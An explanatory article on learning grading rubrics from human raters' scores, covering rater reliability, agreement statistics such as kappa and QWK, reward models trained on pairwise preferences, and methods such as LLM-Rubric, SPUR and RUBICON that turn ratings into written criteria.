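# Learning a rubric from human raters' scores and applying it to every interaction

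## What does it mean to learn a rubric from raters' scores?

Learning a rubric from raters' scores is a way of grading more material than people can read. People score a small sample of conversations, essays or answers, and a model fitted to their scores grades the rest by whatever standard those scores reflect. Researchers have built essay graders this way since the 1960s, and AI developers now use the method to train language models and evaluate their answers.

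A service might handle a million chats a month, too many for its staff to read. Instead, they sample 1,000 chats and have people rate each one. They then fit a model to those ratings, adjusting it until its scores come close to the raters' scores. They leave some of the rated chats out of the fitting so they can test the model on chats that are new to it. Finally, they run the model on the remaining 999,000 chats, so that every chat has a score.

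Raters are the people who score the sample. A rating is one rater's score, label or preference for one item. A learned grader is the fitted model.

### Written rubrics and inferred ones

A rubric is a set of criteria, with levels or weights, for scoring an item. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, express the result as a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

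Each s is the item's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose the chat service gives 5 points for solving the customer's problem, 3 for accurate information and 2 for courtesy. A chat that solves the problem accurately but curtly gets 8 out of 10.

A manager can write a rubric before anyone rates anything and give it to human scorers or a language model. A language model that applies a rubric it was given, without being fitted to human ratings, is called a prompted grader. Learning a rubric means starting with the ratings and looking for the criteria and weights that would have produced them.

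People usually take this longer route because nobody can write the rubric down. An experienced supervisor may spot a bad chat in seconds and still struggle to list what is wrong with it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) describes the criteria of experts and organisations as often tacit and hard to draw out by asking. Experts who do write their criteria down can also get them wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks for AI systems. Ten gave more weight to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

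An inferred rubric may be wrong at first, so Yoshida and colleagues treat their first version as a hypothesis. A language model uses it to predict the comments that experts would leave on a draft, then revises the rubric where the predictions are wrong.

The inferred standard can be implicit or explicit. An implicit standard is spread over the numerical weights of a neural network, so when the network gives a chat 3.7, nobody can read the reason from the weights. An explicit standard is a list of criteria in ordinary language that people can inspect and edit. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on RewardBench2, a test of how often a grader picks the better answer. A small language model using a written rubric derived from only 70 human preferences between pairs of answers scored 80.9%, against 78.2% for a grader of the same size trained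 on 26 million pairs. The comparison somewhat overstates what the 70 pairs contributed, because the same language model scored about 74% with no rubric. Most of the knowledge required to judge answers was already in the model, and the rubric guided how it was applied.

### Kinds of rating

Raters can express a judgment in several ways, and the choice affects what a model can learn. A scale, say from 1 to 5, records how good a chat was, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A yes/no rating ("did the assistant solve the problem?") is easier to give consistently but carries less detail. Thumbs up or down is a yes/no rating that usually comes from users. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but they come only from users who choose to give them.

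In a pairwise preference, the rater sees two items and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that, at least in some domains, people could compare two clips of behaviour more easily than they could score one. But a preference records only which item is better, so if both chats were terrible, the data don't show it.

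### Reliability, validity and error

Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring of the same item gives the same result, and it is often lower than people expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. "Slightly better" verdicts were so unstable that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing their models.

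Classical test theory, the standard account of such inconsistency, splits each score in two. In the notation of Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, the score that rater j gives to item i is

X = T + ε

where T is the item's "true score" and ε is an error that averages zero. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between items:

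reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of ε)

If the two variances are equal, a single rating has a reliability of 0.5. Averaging two independent ratings halves the error variance and raises reliability to 0.67. Averaging eight raises it to 0.89.

Averaging works because ε is random error, which varies from one rating to the next, as when a rater is tired or misreads a line. Averaging doesn't remove systematic error, which recurs in the same direction for the same kind of item. If the service's raters all score long replies one point too high, hiring more raters like them won't correct the scores, and a model fitted to 1,000 of their ratings will learn the bonus for length as readily as anything else they reward.

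The term "true score" makes this problem easy to miss. Uto defines the true score, T, as the expected score across a whole population of raters, so T includes any bias that the population shares. Whether T is worth measuring depends on its validity, meaning how well it measures the quality it is meant to measure. If raters all reward length in the same way, their scores are highly reliable but a poor guide to whether customers got help.

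### Three targets

People who call a grader "accurate" may mean that it matches the score a rater gave, the score the rater would give on reflection, or the real quality of the interaction. Suppose an assistant tells a customer, warmly and clearly, that a refund will arrive in five days, and the rater gives the chat 5 out of 5. With more time and the refund policy open, the same rater would notice that refunds take ten days and give it 3. In fact the purchase did not qualify for a refund at all, which the transcript does not show, and the chat left the customer worse off, so its real quality is lower than either score.

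Researchers have measured how the scores raters give differ from the scores they would give on reflection by asking them to review their judgments. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same four reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing who had written what. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still stood by their reasons. This separates mistakes from honest disagreement, since two opposite labels can both pass the review.

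Raters also tend to agree more after a second look. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), agreement between raters rose from the first pass to the second on all three tasks. But the second pass included peer revision, so some of the rise may come from raters moving towards one another rather than towards a better answer.

Sometimes a rater has no reflective score to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people who gave the same exchange different scores on different occasions. One rater gave a reply that merely repeated the prompt a 47 one time and a 1 another time, which the study attributes to confusion about the task. Other raters seem to have had no settled opinion, or to have formed one on the spot. The study classified only one case as a genuine but unstable preference.

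Even a careful rater may be unable to judge an answer's real quality. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers ask an AI assistant whether a medical-records program met the requirements of US health-privacy law. The programmers rated the answers about 3.3 out of 4 on average. The assistant's verdicts had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.38 when compared with the correct answers, which two experts had worked out separately, and its pointers to the relevant code scored 0.20. In one case, the assistant cited code for resetting a password as proof that the program had a procedure for creating one, and the programmer strongly agreed.

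A grader fitted to the scores raters gave predicts those scores. We need further evidence to claim that it also predicts the scores raters would give on reflection, or that it tracks real quality. That evidence could be second ratings or, for a refund request, a record of whether the refund arrived.

### Measuring agreement

Most evaluations of learned graders compare their scores with the scores that raters gave. Suppose a rater and the grader each sort 100 chats into poor, fair and good (the numbers are invented):

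| | Grader: poor | Grader: fair | Grader: good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater: poor** | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| **Rater: fair** | 6 | 16 | 8 | 30 |
| **Rater: good** | 2 | 8 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of chats on the diagonal, which is (12 + 16 + 40) / 100 = 68%. This simple measure is easy to inflate. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the example of an observer who always answers "no" and agrees with a colleague in 80% of cases, only because the colleague says "no" 80% of the time.

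Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the rater and the grader sorted chats independently but kept their overall proportions, both would say "poor" in 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, "fair" in 0.3 × 0.3 and "good" in 0.5 × 0.5, which adds up to 0.38. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

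κ = (0.68 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Bland's observer who always says "no" gets 0.

Kappa penalises all misses equally, although calling a poor chat "good" is worse than calling it "fair". *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) added partial credit for near misses. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual version for ordered levels, penalises each miss by the square of its distance, so a miss by one level is penalised a quarter as much as a miss by two. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the actual penalty to the penalty expected by chance, and it is 0.64 for the table. If the four misses by two levels became misses by one, with all the totals unchanged, exact agreement and kappa would stay the same, but QWK would rise to 0.74.

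The offset, which is the average difference between the grader's scores and the raters', shows whether the grader is too generous or too harsh. None of the figures above shows this. In the table, the offset is zero because the scores that are too high and too low cancel out.

Kappa and QWK also depend on which items are scored. In a simple model from Bland, two observers who are each right 90% of the time reach a kappa of 0.64 if the correct answer is "yes" for half the items, but only 0.25 if it is "yes" for 5% of them. A chat service looking for rare, serious failures should therefore expect low kappas even from good graders. QWK is also sensitive to the range of scores. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example in which one rater scores two items 1 and 2, the other scores them 2 and 1, and both agree on a third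 item. Their QWK is 0.50 if the third item scores 3 and 0.78 if it scores 4. Essay-scoring research has relied on QWK for over two decades, but *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) found it unstable or misleading under some conditions of sample size, class balance and score range.

A grader's QWK also needs to be compared with a human baseline. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of images again after six months, and their new scores had a QWK of only 0.54 with their earlier ones. Most of the differences were of a single level. A grader with the same QWK against that person's scores would match them about as well as they matched themselves.

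### A short history

Ellis Page, an educational researcher at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. His paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes how at least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, while a computer measured 30 surface features such as word length and the number of commas. A regression then weighted the features to predict the teachers' ratings. On 138 new essays, the computer's grades correlated with the teachers' grades about as well as the teachers' did with one another. Page said that the program simulated the ratings, and that a "true" analysis of the essay was a separate and harder problem. In the 1990s, Walker, Litman and colleagues applied the idea to conversation in *PARADISE*, using people's satisfaction ratings to learn how much task success and drawbacks such as length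 should count in judging a spoken dialogue system. When Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to 32 of their programmers' dialogues in 2026, task success dropped out as a predictor of satisfaction.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues began the line of work that led to today's language models. They trained a neural network on people's choices between short video clips, then used its scores to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. A learned grader used this way is called a reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. From 2024, researchers also had language models put the raters' standard into words. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024), Lin, Neville and colleagues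 had GPT-4 write criteria for satisfaction from chats that users had marked with a thumb up or down, then apply them to chats nobody had rated.

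## How is a model trained to give the scores raters would give?

### Fitting a weighted sum

The simplest learned grader adds up a few measured features, using weights that bring the total as close as possible to the raters' scores. PARADISE, the 1997 method for judging spoken dialogue systems, works this way. Walker and colleagues start with a measure of success and subtract the costs of achieving it:

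performance = α·N(κ) − w₁·N(c₁) − w₂·N(c₂) − …

Success, κ, is again the kappa statistic, which here measures how well the facts exchanged in a call, such as the departure city, match the facts the task required. The costs, c, are measures that should be low, such as the number of utterances. N converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average, so that the weights are comparable. Users say how satisfied they were, and a linear regression finds the values of α and w that predict their answers with the least squared error.

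Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data from 16 calls to two train-timetable systems. System A asks callers to confirm each detail, while system B carries on and leaves callers to object. A gets more of the facts right, but its calls contain far more "repairs", utterances spent clearing up misunderstandings. The regression gives

performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

On average, A is 0.24 standard deviations above the mean for success and 0.69 above it for repairs. Its performance is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44, compared with +0.44 for B. With so few calls, the difference is not quite statistically significant, but the weights combine two conflicting measures into one score. They can also be used to score later calls without asking the callers to rate them, although Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that the same weights suit other systems or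 tasks.

A formula can predict ratings well and still misdescribe what raters care about. The formula in the example leaves out the number of utterances because it was strongly correlated with repairs (0.91). The data would have looked much the same whether callers disliked long calls or repairs.

The same problem affects the 2026 model that Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues fitted to 32 of their programmers' dialogues. Of 21 candidate features, three survived:

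satisfaction = −0.583·N(words per response) − 0.485·N("given data" turns) + 0.422·N(proactive turns)

The researchers interpret the middle term as a dislike of being flooded with information, but the programmers may have just disliked long conversations. Of the 406 turns, 370 were labelled "given data", and the number of these turns had a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns, a feature the researchers had removed as redundant. Task success was the last feature to drop out, and with 32 dialogues a modest but real effect could easily have missed the cut-off.

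### What squared error and cross-entropy recover

A neural network can take the whole conversation as input, so nobody has to choose the features. Training adjusts its weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ratings. The loss determines what the network learns to predict.

Take squared error first. Suppose several chats look alike to the model, so that it must give them all the same score s, while raters gave them x₁, x₂, … xₙ. The total loss is

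L = (x₁ − s)² + (x₂ − s)² + … + (xₙ − s)²

The squared-error loss is lowest where its slope, −2[(x₁ − s) + … + (xₙ − s)], is zero, which happens when the score s equals the average rating, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. If the ratings were 2, 4, 5 and 5, the best score is 4. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training on squared error therefore produces a model that gives the conditional average, which is the average rating of items the model can't distinguish.

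The grader can distinguish chats only by what is in its input. If the transcript doesn't include the refund policy, the grader may give the same score to a chat with the right refund date and one with the wrong date, even if the raters had the policy open and scored them differently. The grader also learns to predict average ratings, which vary less than individual ratings, so it gives fewer 1s and 5s than the raters did. When half the raters give a chat 1 and half give it 5, the grader's score of 3 doesn't show that they disagreed.

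Cross-entropy suits labels. Suppose k of n raters said that a chat solved the customer's problem, and the model gives "solved" a probability of p. The loss is

L = −k·ln(p) − (n − k)·ln(1 − p)

If k of n raters chose a label and the model gives that label probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is zero when k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), which gives p = k/n. If seven of ten raters said "solved", the best prediction is 0.7. The same result holds with more than two labels, so the best prediction for each label is the share of raters who chose it.

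On a 1-to-5 scale, cross-entropy doesn't account for 4 being closer to 5 than 1 is. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) instead uses the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities that a rating is at most 1, at most 2, and so on. Average squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the share of ratings at or below that step, so this loss also recovers the share of raters who gave each score, while penalising distant misses more heavily.

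### Learning from pairs

Reward models usually learn from pairwise preferences, which contain no scores. Training therefore needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score, r, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. Turning the formula round gives the gap that corresponds to any preference:

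r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 70% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% preference gives a gap of 2.2. The gap reflects how consistently raters prefer A, not how much better A is, so two answers that differ only by an obvious typo could have a large gap.

In the model, gaps between scores also add up. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is 1.69, which implies that 84% prefer A to C. Real raters might instead prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

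The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. A reward model's score of 3.7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a chat service that wanted scores out of 5 would need some ordinary ratings to set the scale.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. The procedure starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and changes it to output a single number, the score. For each pair, the model scores the conversation once with the preferred reply and once with the rejected one. The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the rater's choice. When A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, a rater who picks A adds 0.36 to the loss and one who picks B adds about 1.2. This loss is the cross-entropy for predicting which reply won,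 so training pushes the gap between the scores towards the value that predicts the observed share of wins.

Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between assistant replies. Using only the text, none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They then added four explicit features: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely its meaning matched the prompt. The best score rose to 0.84. A model can in principle work out a reply's length from the text, so the gain suggests that the models had missed useful information in the text. It doesn't show whether raters were right to respond to those features.

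### LLM-Rubric, step by step

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Rubric*, combined a written rubric, a language model and a small network fitted to individual raters. Their test case was an assistant that answers questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers write nine multiple-choice questions. Eight cover particular qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, and one asks for overall satisfaction from 1 to 4.
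2. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each question separately. The researchers record the probability it gives to every option, for example 10% for a 1, 20% for a 2, 50% for a 3 and 20% for a 4.
3. All these probabilities go into a small neural network. Each layer has one set of weights that applies to every rater and another set for the particular rater whose answer it is predicting.
4. The network outputs a probability for each answer that rater might give. Training uses cross-entropy, first on all nine questions and then on satisfaction alone.
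5. The average of the predicted distribution becomes the score, because the average minimises squared error. With 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, it would be 2.8.

The rater-specific weights let the network distinguish the quality of a conversation from the generosity of its raters. If a conversation got high scores only from raters who give everyone high scores, the network can still predict a low score from a different rater.

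For training, Hashemi and colleagues generated 250 artificial conversations on 50 topics. Three people from a pool of 24 rated each conversation, which produced 741 usable sets of answers, about 31 per rater. For the final test, 13 of the same raters held 223 real conversations with the assistant and rated their own. The table shows the results for overall satisfaction on these real conversations. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and lower is better.

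| Method | Typical error | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's most likely answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Average of the language model's answer | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Same score for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| Satisfaction answer only, fitted to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, fitted to each rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Asking the language model directly was worse than ignoring the conversation and always giving the average score. Fitting its satisfaction answer to each rater barely helped. Most of the improvement came from adding the eight narrower questions.

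The two figures in the last row are hard to reconcile. If both describe the same pooled ratings, a correlation of 0.35 should leave an error of about 0.75, and an error of 0.42 would require a correlation of about 0.85. Both could be right if the correlation was calculated separately for each rater and raters differed mainly in their usual score. The order of the methods is therefore safer to rely on than the size of the gain.

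Hashemi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the rater-specific weights, the error rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Dropping the question about whether claims had citations cut the correlation to 0.08, while dropping the one about redundancy changed almost nothing. When they gave the network the raters' own answers to the eight narrower questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The main weakness was therefore GPT-3.5's answers to those questions, since the network could combine good answers well. More ratings would have helped little, because performance was already reasonable with a fifth of the training data and had levelled off by the time the network had all of it.

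If a grader predicts the scores of 24 different people, the service using it must still decide whose score to report. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions for a fixed group of trusted raters. Lawyers searching for relevant documents might instead take the highest prediction, so that they review any document that even one trusted colleague would have flagged.

Since 2024, researchers have continued to fit a small component to human ratings without retraining the language model. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, predict how a group's ratings will be distributed without modelling each rater separately. They apply their correction inside the language model, where it can use information that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

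### How much of the model to change

An organisation with a prompted grader and some human ratings can put rated examples in the prompt, fit a layer to the grader's output or internal state, or fine-tune the grader itself.

Putting examples in the prompt requires the least data, perhaps a handful of scored chats, and no training. The examples can show the language model what raters value and how they use the scale. But the model's scores aren't guaranteed to match the raters' scores, even on those examples, and long conversations soon fill the prompt. In a pilot experiment with GPT-3.5, Hashemi and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding examples, though newer models may make better use of them.

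The simplest fitted layer is a formula that converts the grader's scores to the raters' scale. If the grader averages 3 and the raters average 4, adding 1 removes the offset. A stretch can correct the spread as well:

new score = raters' average + (raters' spread / grader's spread) × (old score − grader's average)

If the spreads (standard deviations) are 1 for the raters and 0.5 for the grader, an old score of 3.5 becomes 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) recommend this formula and find that 32 rated conversations are enough to fit it. They tested it on recorded conversations between strangers, who had reported afterwards how well the conversations went. With a well-chosen set of 32, the average distance between the graders' score distribution and the humans' fell from 0.69 to 0.48.

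Fitting a straight line by squared error stretches the scores less, because it multiplies the stretch by the correlation between grader and raters. With a correlation of 0.3, the 3.5 in the example would become only 4.3. That is the better guess for a single chat, so squared error is the right choice when the goal is the smallest error on each chat. But a million such guesses would bunch around the average, so estimating what share of a service's chats deserve a 1 requires the full stretch.

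Neither version changes the order of the chats, so a grader that ranks a rude chat above a helpful one will still do so after any shift or stretch. Züfle and colleagues applied their formulas to 200 new phone calls about flight bookings, with no further fitting. The graders' scores moved onto a common scale, but the graders remained poor at picking the call that handled the task better. None did better than always choosing the shorter call, which was right 65% of the time. Human raters matched the majority of their colleagues 84% of the time.

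In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of converting a grader's scores to the raters' scale, using four language models and five sets of human ratings. Their preferred method, quantile matching, gives a chat at the grader's 80th percentile the score at the raters' 80th percentile. It can change the shape of the scale as well as shift and stretch it, and it cut the average error by 31%. The typical rank correlation with raters stayed at 0.49 across all the methods. Fitting to 200 rated examples came within about 6% of the best result, and fitting to 100 came within about 9%.

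None of the methods did well on BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric. A single conversion works only if a 3 means roughly the same thing on every item. The same limit applies when a grader scores long replies a point too high but short ones accurately. Subtracting half a point from every score would correct the average, but nearly every individual score would still be wrong.

Correcting errors like that requires more information than the final score, such as the probabilities behind the grader's answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted a simple regression to these probabilities with few human labels, in a setting where fine-tuning would be difficult, and consistently improved on the raw judgments. The hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads, is a richer source. Lyu and colleagues train a small component to adjust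 the hidden state at one layer, and the rest of the model, which is unchanged, then produces the ratings. On benchmarks with ordered ratings, this raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.45 to 0.58, an improvement that shifting or stretching the grader's scores could not have produced.

A model's hidden states may contain information that its answers don't reveal. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small model could judge whether answers to science questions met particular criteria. The model's yes/no verdicts had an F1 score of 0.44, while a linear classifier trained on its hidden states scored 0.84. The verdicts of a model nearly five times as large scored 0.61. However, the classifier was trained to predict GPT-4o's labels, so the study doesn't show that it would match human raters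 as well. Its training data also covered 1,000 questions, each with two answers and six to eleven criteria, which is far more data than is needed to shift or stretch a model's scores.

Fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, so it can alter how the model reads a conversation as well as how it scores one. Low-rank adaptation, which Oprea and Bâra used, reduces how many numbers must be trained. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights, it trains two smaller tables, 1,000 × 8 and 8 × 1,000, and adds their product to the original, so it trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning matched the spread of human ratings somewhat better than their hidden-state correction did, but it trained about 88 times as many numbers.

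Fine-tuning doesn't always improve accuracy. On a second set of criteria, it raised the accuracy of Xie, Zhao and colleagues' small model from 52% to 90%, slightly above the linear classifier's 88%, but lowered the larger model's accuracy from 89% to 85%. A fine-tuned grader also needs retraining whenever its owner changes the rubric or the underlying model, whereas refitting a shift and stretch takes only a few dozen ratings.

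### Testing on new items and new raters

A flexible model can memorise its training ratings, so researchers must test it on other ratings to find out whether it learned the standard. They usually divide the data into three parts: one to fit the model, one to choose settings such as when to stop training, and one for a single final test. With little data, they may use cross-validation instead. For example, they split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test.

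Related ratings have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. If three people rate the same chat, and two of the ratings go into training and one into the test, the model can score well by remembering the chat. Hashemi and colleagues therefore split their data by conversation, and Lyu and colleagues also keep related examples together.

Everyone in Hashemi and colleagues' final test had also rated training conversations, so the test measured how well the network predicts familiar raters' scores on new conversations. Its accuracy for new raters needs a separate test, because it would have no weights specific to them and would have to rely on the shared ones. Researchers could train the network on all the ratings from, say, 20 of the 24 raters, then test how well it predicts the other four raters' scores.

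The strictest test holds out both raters and chats. Suppose the chat service trains on 20 raters and 800 chats, then tests on four other raters and 200 other chats. The drawback is that it must discard the 20 raters' scores for the test chats and the four raters' scores for the training chats. But the service needs this test to claim that its grader has learned a standard other raters share, rather than the habits of the 20 people it hired.

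## How can the raters' standard be turned into written criteria?

Researchers give a language model a set of rated items and have it write criteria that distinguish the highly rated items from the poorly rated ones. A language model then scores new items by those criteria. The grader is still learned, because the ratings shaped the criteria, even though nobody adjusted the model's weights.

### From thumbs to criteria

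The early model of this method is Microsoft's SPUR, short for Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics. Lin and colleagues built it for Bing Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot whose users can give a conversation a thumb up or down. SPUR runs GPT-4 through three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a rated conversation. The prompt reveals whether the user liked it and asks how the user expressed that. GPT-4 lists up to three reasons, which must come from the text, or answers "none" if it can't find any.
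2. GPT-4 condenses the reasons into criteria. There are too many reasons for one prompt, so it takes them 100 at a time. It turns the first batch into ten criteria, reads the next batch together with those ten, writes a new list, and continues to the last batch. Liked and disliked conversations go through separately, which produces ten satisfaction criteria and ten dissatisfaction criteria.
3. GPT-4 applies all twenty criteria to a new conversation. A criterion that doesn't apply scores 0. One that does apply scores from 1 to 10, depending on how much GPT-4 expects it to affect the user's overall satisfaction.

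The final score is a subtraction:

score = sum of satisfaction scores − sum of dissatisfaction scores

It can range from −100 to 100. Every criterion enters the sum directly, whereas LLM-Rubric fits a small network to determine how much each answer should count.

Suppose a customer asks the chat service when a refund will arrive. The assistant explains how to request a refund, so the customer asks again, and the assistant says it will take five days. The customer writes "Great, thanks!", asks whether exchanges take as long, and gives a thumbs-up. In the first step, GPT-4 might note that the customer thanked the assistant and asked a follow-up question. Other conversations yield similar reasons in different words, and the second step merges them into the criteria that Lin and colleagues label "Gratitude" and "Follow-up".

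Now suppose an identical chat arrives without a thumb. GPT-4 might score it as follows (the scores are invented, but the criteria are from the Copilot rubric):

| Criterion | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude: the user thanks or compliments the assistant | satisfaction | 8 |
| Follow-up: the user asks for more, out of interest | satisfaction | 4 |
| No frustration: the user shows no negative emotion | satisfaction | 5 |
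| Repetition: the user has to repeat a request | dissatisfaction | 6 |
| Irrelevant information: a reply misses the user's need | dissatisfaction | 4 |
| The other fifteen criteria | both | 0 |

The total is 17 − 10 = 7, a mildly positive score. The score is still 7 if refunds really take ten days, because the scoring prompt instructs GPT-4 to evaluate what the user wrote and to read the assistant's replies only for context. Even the "Errors" criterion applies only when the user points out a mistake. SPUR can therefore detect that a customer is pleased, but it cannot detect a false answer that the customer believed.

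### How well SPUR worked

Lin and colleagues learned the Copilot rubric from about 400 conversations and tested it on tens of thousands of others. Their method, SPUR, reached an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100. GPT-4 without a rubric scored 68.3, and 61.9 when its prompt included two rated examples. Lin and colleagues think the examples biased its decisions.

A much simpler model, a linear regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), came close to SPUR on Copilot, scoring 73.3. So the main advantage of the written criteria there was that people could read them. SPUR's lead was far larger on three smaller sets of conversations with task-oriented assistants, where it scored between 59 and 73 and the regression scored between 29 and 39.

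A rubric learned on one dataset can work poorly on another. Lin and colleagues first scored the same three datasets with the Copilot rubric, then learned a new rubric for each. Relearning improved F1 by 20.8%, 9.5% and 9.2%, an average of 13%. The largest gain was for a booking assistant, where six of the ten satisfaction criteria and eight of the ten dissatisfaction criteria were new. One new criterion covered users who had to settle for an option they liked less. The final scores imply that the Copilot rubric did worse than no rubric at all on two of the three datasets.

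A bigger obstacle was the cost of running GPT-4 on every conversation, since Copilot had already held more than 5 billion. Lin and colleagues therefore tried distillation, which trains a cheap model to copy an expensive one. They used GPT-4 to mark whether a criterion applied to each conversation in a training set, then trained a logistic regression to predict those marks from the conversation's embedding.

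They did this for two of the twenty criteria, gratitude and negative feedback, and ran both classifiers in production for a week. Users praised less and complained more in their written messages than in their thumbs ratings, so a service that counts only thumbs will overestimate how satisfied its users are. Thanks and complaints are probably among the easiest criteria to copy, because people express them in familiar words. A criterion such as "the answer was too complex for this user" could be much harder. Lin and colleagues say the approach still needs a thorough study.

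In an experiment with 400 to 90,000 training conversations, SPUR performed best when data was scarce, but with more data the best method was a linear regression that combined SPUR's twenty scores with the embedding's 1,536 numbers. A regression can keep adjusting its weights as data is added, while a list of twenty sentences has little room for more detail. Adding the twenty scores to the embedding consistently improved results, so the criteria captured some information that was not in the embedding.

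### Testing criteria before keeping them

SPUR doesn't test whether individual criteria help predict ratings. GPT-4 also rewrites the list after every batch, so a useful criterion from an early batch can disappear. Later methods generate extra criteria and use the ratings to choose which to keep.

*RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) did this for an assistant that helps programmers debug code. Programmers may not say whether they are pleased while they are debugging, which gives SPUR little evidence to learn from. The researchers collected 100 chats, and two researchers judged whether each chat had given the programmer concrete help. They divided most of the chats between them, but both independently labelled 20 and agreed on 17 of those.

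RUBICON keeps SPUR's first step but adds a description of the debugging task to the prompts. The prompt for writing criteria also includes the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that good conversation is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Each batch of reasons adds new criteria to a pool. RUBICON then starts from an empty rubric and repeatedly adds the criterion that best separates the scores of good and bad chats.

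On 50 held-out chats, RUBICON had an F1 of 80.0, against 64.4 for a SPUR rubric learned from the same data. Biyani and colleagues also measured the share of chats each rubric could classify with at least 90% precision when doubtful chats were left unclassified. It was 84% for RUBICON and 28% for SPUR.

However, a person might have done nearly as well in an hour. An experienced engineer replaced seven of the twenty Bing Copilot criteria by intuition. The edited rubric had an F1 of 78.6 and the same accuracy as RUBICON, 76%, but it could classify only 64% of chats with high precision. RUBICON also depended heavily on what its designers wrote in the prompts. Without the task description and Grice's maxims, its accuracy fell to 50%, because it labelled every test chat as good.

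Pairwise preferences call for a slightly different procedure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) treats the task as compression. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, known as a constitution. The inverse problem starts with the judgments and looks for a constitution, c, that would reproduce them:

maximise agreement(c), where c has at most n principles

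Agreement is the percentage of pairs for which a language model following constitution c picks the same answer as the rater. The limit on length is essential because without it, a constitution could include a separate principle for every pair and reproduce all the ratings without summarising anything.

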